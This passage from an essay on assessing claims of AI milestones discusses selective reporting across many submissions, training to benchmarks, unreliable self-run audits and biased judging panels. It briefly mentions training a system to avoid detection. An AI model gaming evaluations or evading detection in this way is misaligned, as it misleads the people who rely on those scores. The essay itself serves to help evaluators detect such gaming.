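The outsider's verdict could read: "With two researchers choosing among 60 drafts and answering the reviewers, Orrin produced a paper that a selective conference accepted and whose main result others roughly reproduced." This is a real achievement, but the company claimed more. To test the larger claim, an outside group could draw 20 of the other drafts at random and pay reviewers to score them blind alongside human-written papers. The verdict should also record that Larkfield used the reviewers' time without their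 agreement, which was wrong of the company but doesn't make the paper any worse.

Now suppose Larkfield had submitted more papers. The table sets the drafts aside and shows what a reader who started at 20% should believe.

| Papers submitted | Reader knows only that at least one got in | Reader knows that exactly one got in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 37% | 31% |
| 40 | 20% | Almost 0% |

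One acceptance in forty submissions counts heavily against Orrin, although one in two would still count in its favour. If Orrin's papers were only as good as those the conference usually rejects, about seven of the forty would have got in by luck, so a single acceptance suggests that most of them were worse than that. The record would support the claim only if the conference had accepted at least 13.

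The 39 rejections wouldn't make the accepted paper wrong, and its main result would still have held up in the rerun. The outsider could praise the paper but still reject the claim about the system.

If Larkfield refused to say how many attempts it made, the outsider should assume it made more than one, because a company that succeeded on its only attempt would have good reason to say so.

### Training to the test

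Once a milestone is public, developers can train for it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists this among the problems with AI benchmarks, along with contamination, where test material appears in the training data. It draws on measurement theory, which psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire measures the intended trait. Such methods may show that a score no longer reflects the ability, but they can't keep developers from training for the score.

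An organiser can make this harder by publishing the rules but writing new questions for every round. It can also run an unannounced second test of the same ability in a different form. If a system writes excellent history essays for the milestone but poor ones for a different mark scheme, its training was probably narrow.

Training to the test is welcome when it makes a system more useful. Training a system to produce results that others can reproduce does this, even if the developer's only aim was to meet a milestone, but training it to avoid detection does not.

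### Audits that companies run themselves

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

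Only one party had reported on 98.2% of the pairs, so there was usually nothing to compare a result with. Where several organisations had published the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The organisations may have set up the tests differently, and the figure doesn't show whose scores were higher, so it doesn't prove that developers inflate theirs. But a second organisation may well get a different score, so a milestone shouldn't rest on the developer's own audit. The drafter should name an outside auditor, paid from a fund that the developer doesn't control.

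### Friendly and hostile judges

Judges who volunteer may be unusually keen for AI to do well, or may hope it fails. In comments on LessWrong's announcement of its labelling policy, one reader said that posts whose authors admitted moderate AI help had never been worth the time, and another said they mostly skipped the labelled sections.

The organiser should therefore publish how many people it invited and how many agreed. Sixteen judges who accepted out of twenty invited are much more likely to be typical than sixteen out of four hundred. When blinding is impossible, as with the Nobel milestone, the developer and a known sceptic could each nominate half the panel, and every judge could publish reasons for their ranking. If the sceptic's nominees also rank the discovery highly, the developer's choice of friendly judges can't explain the result.
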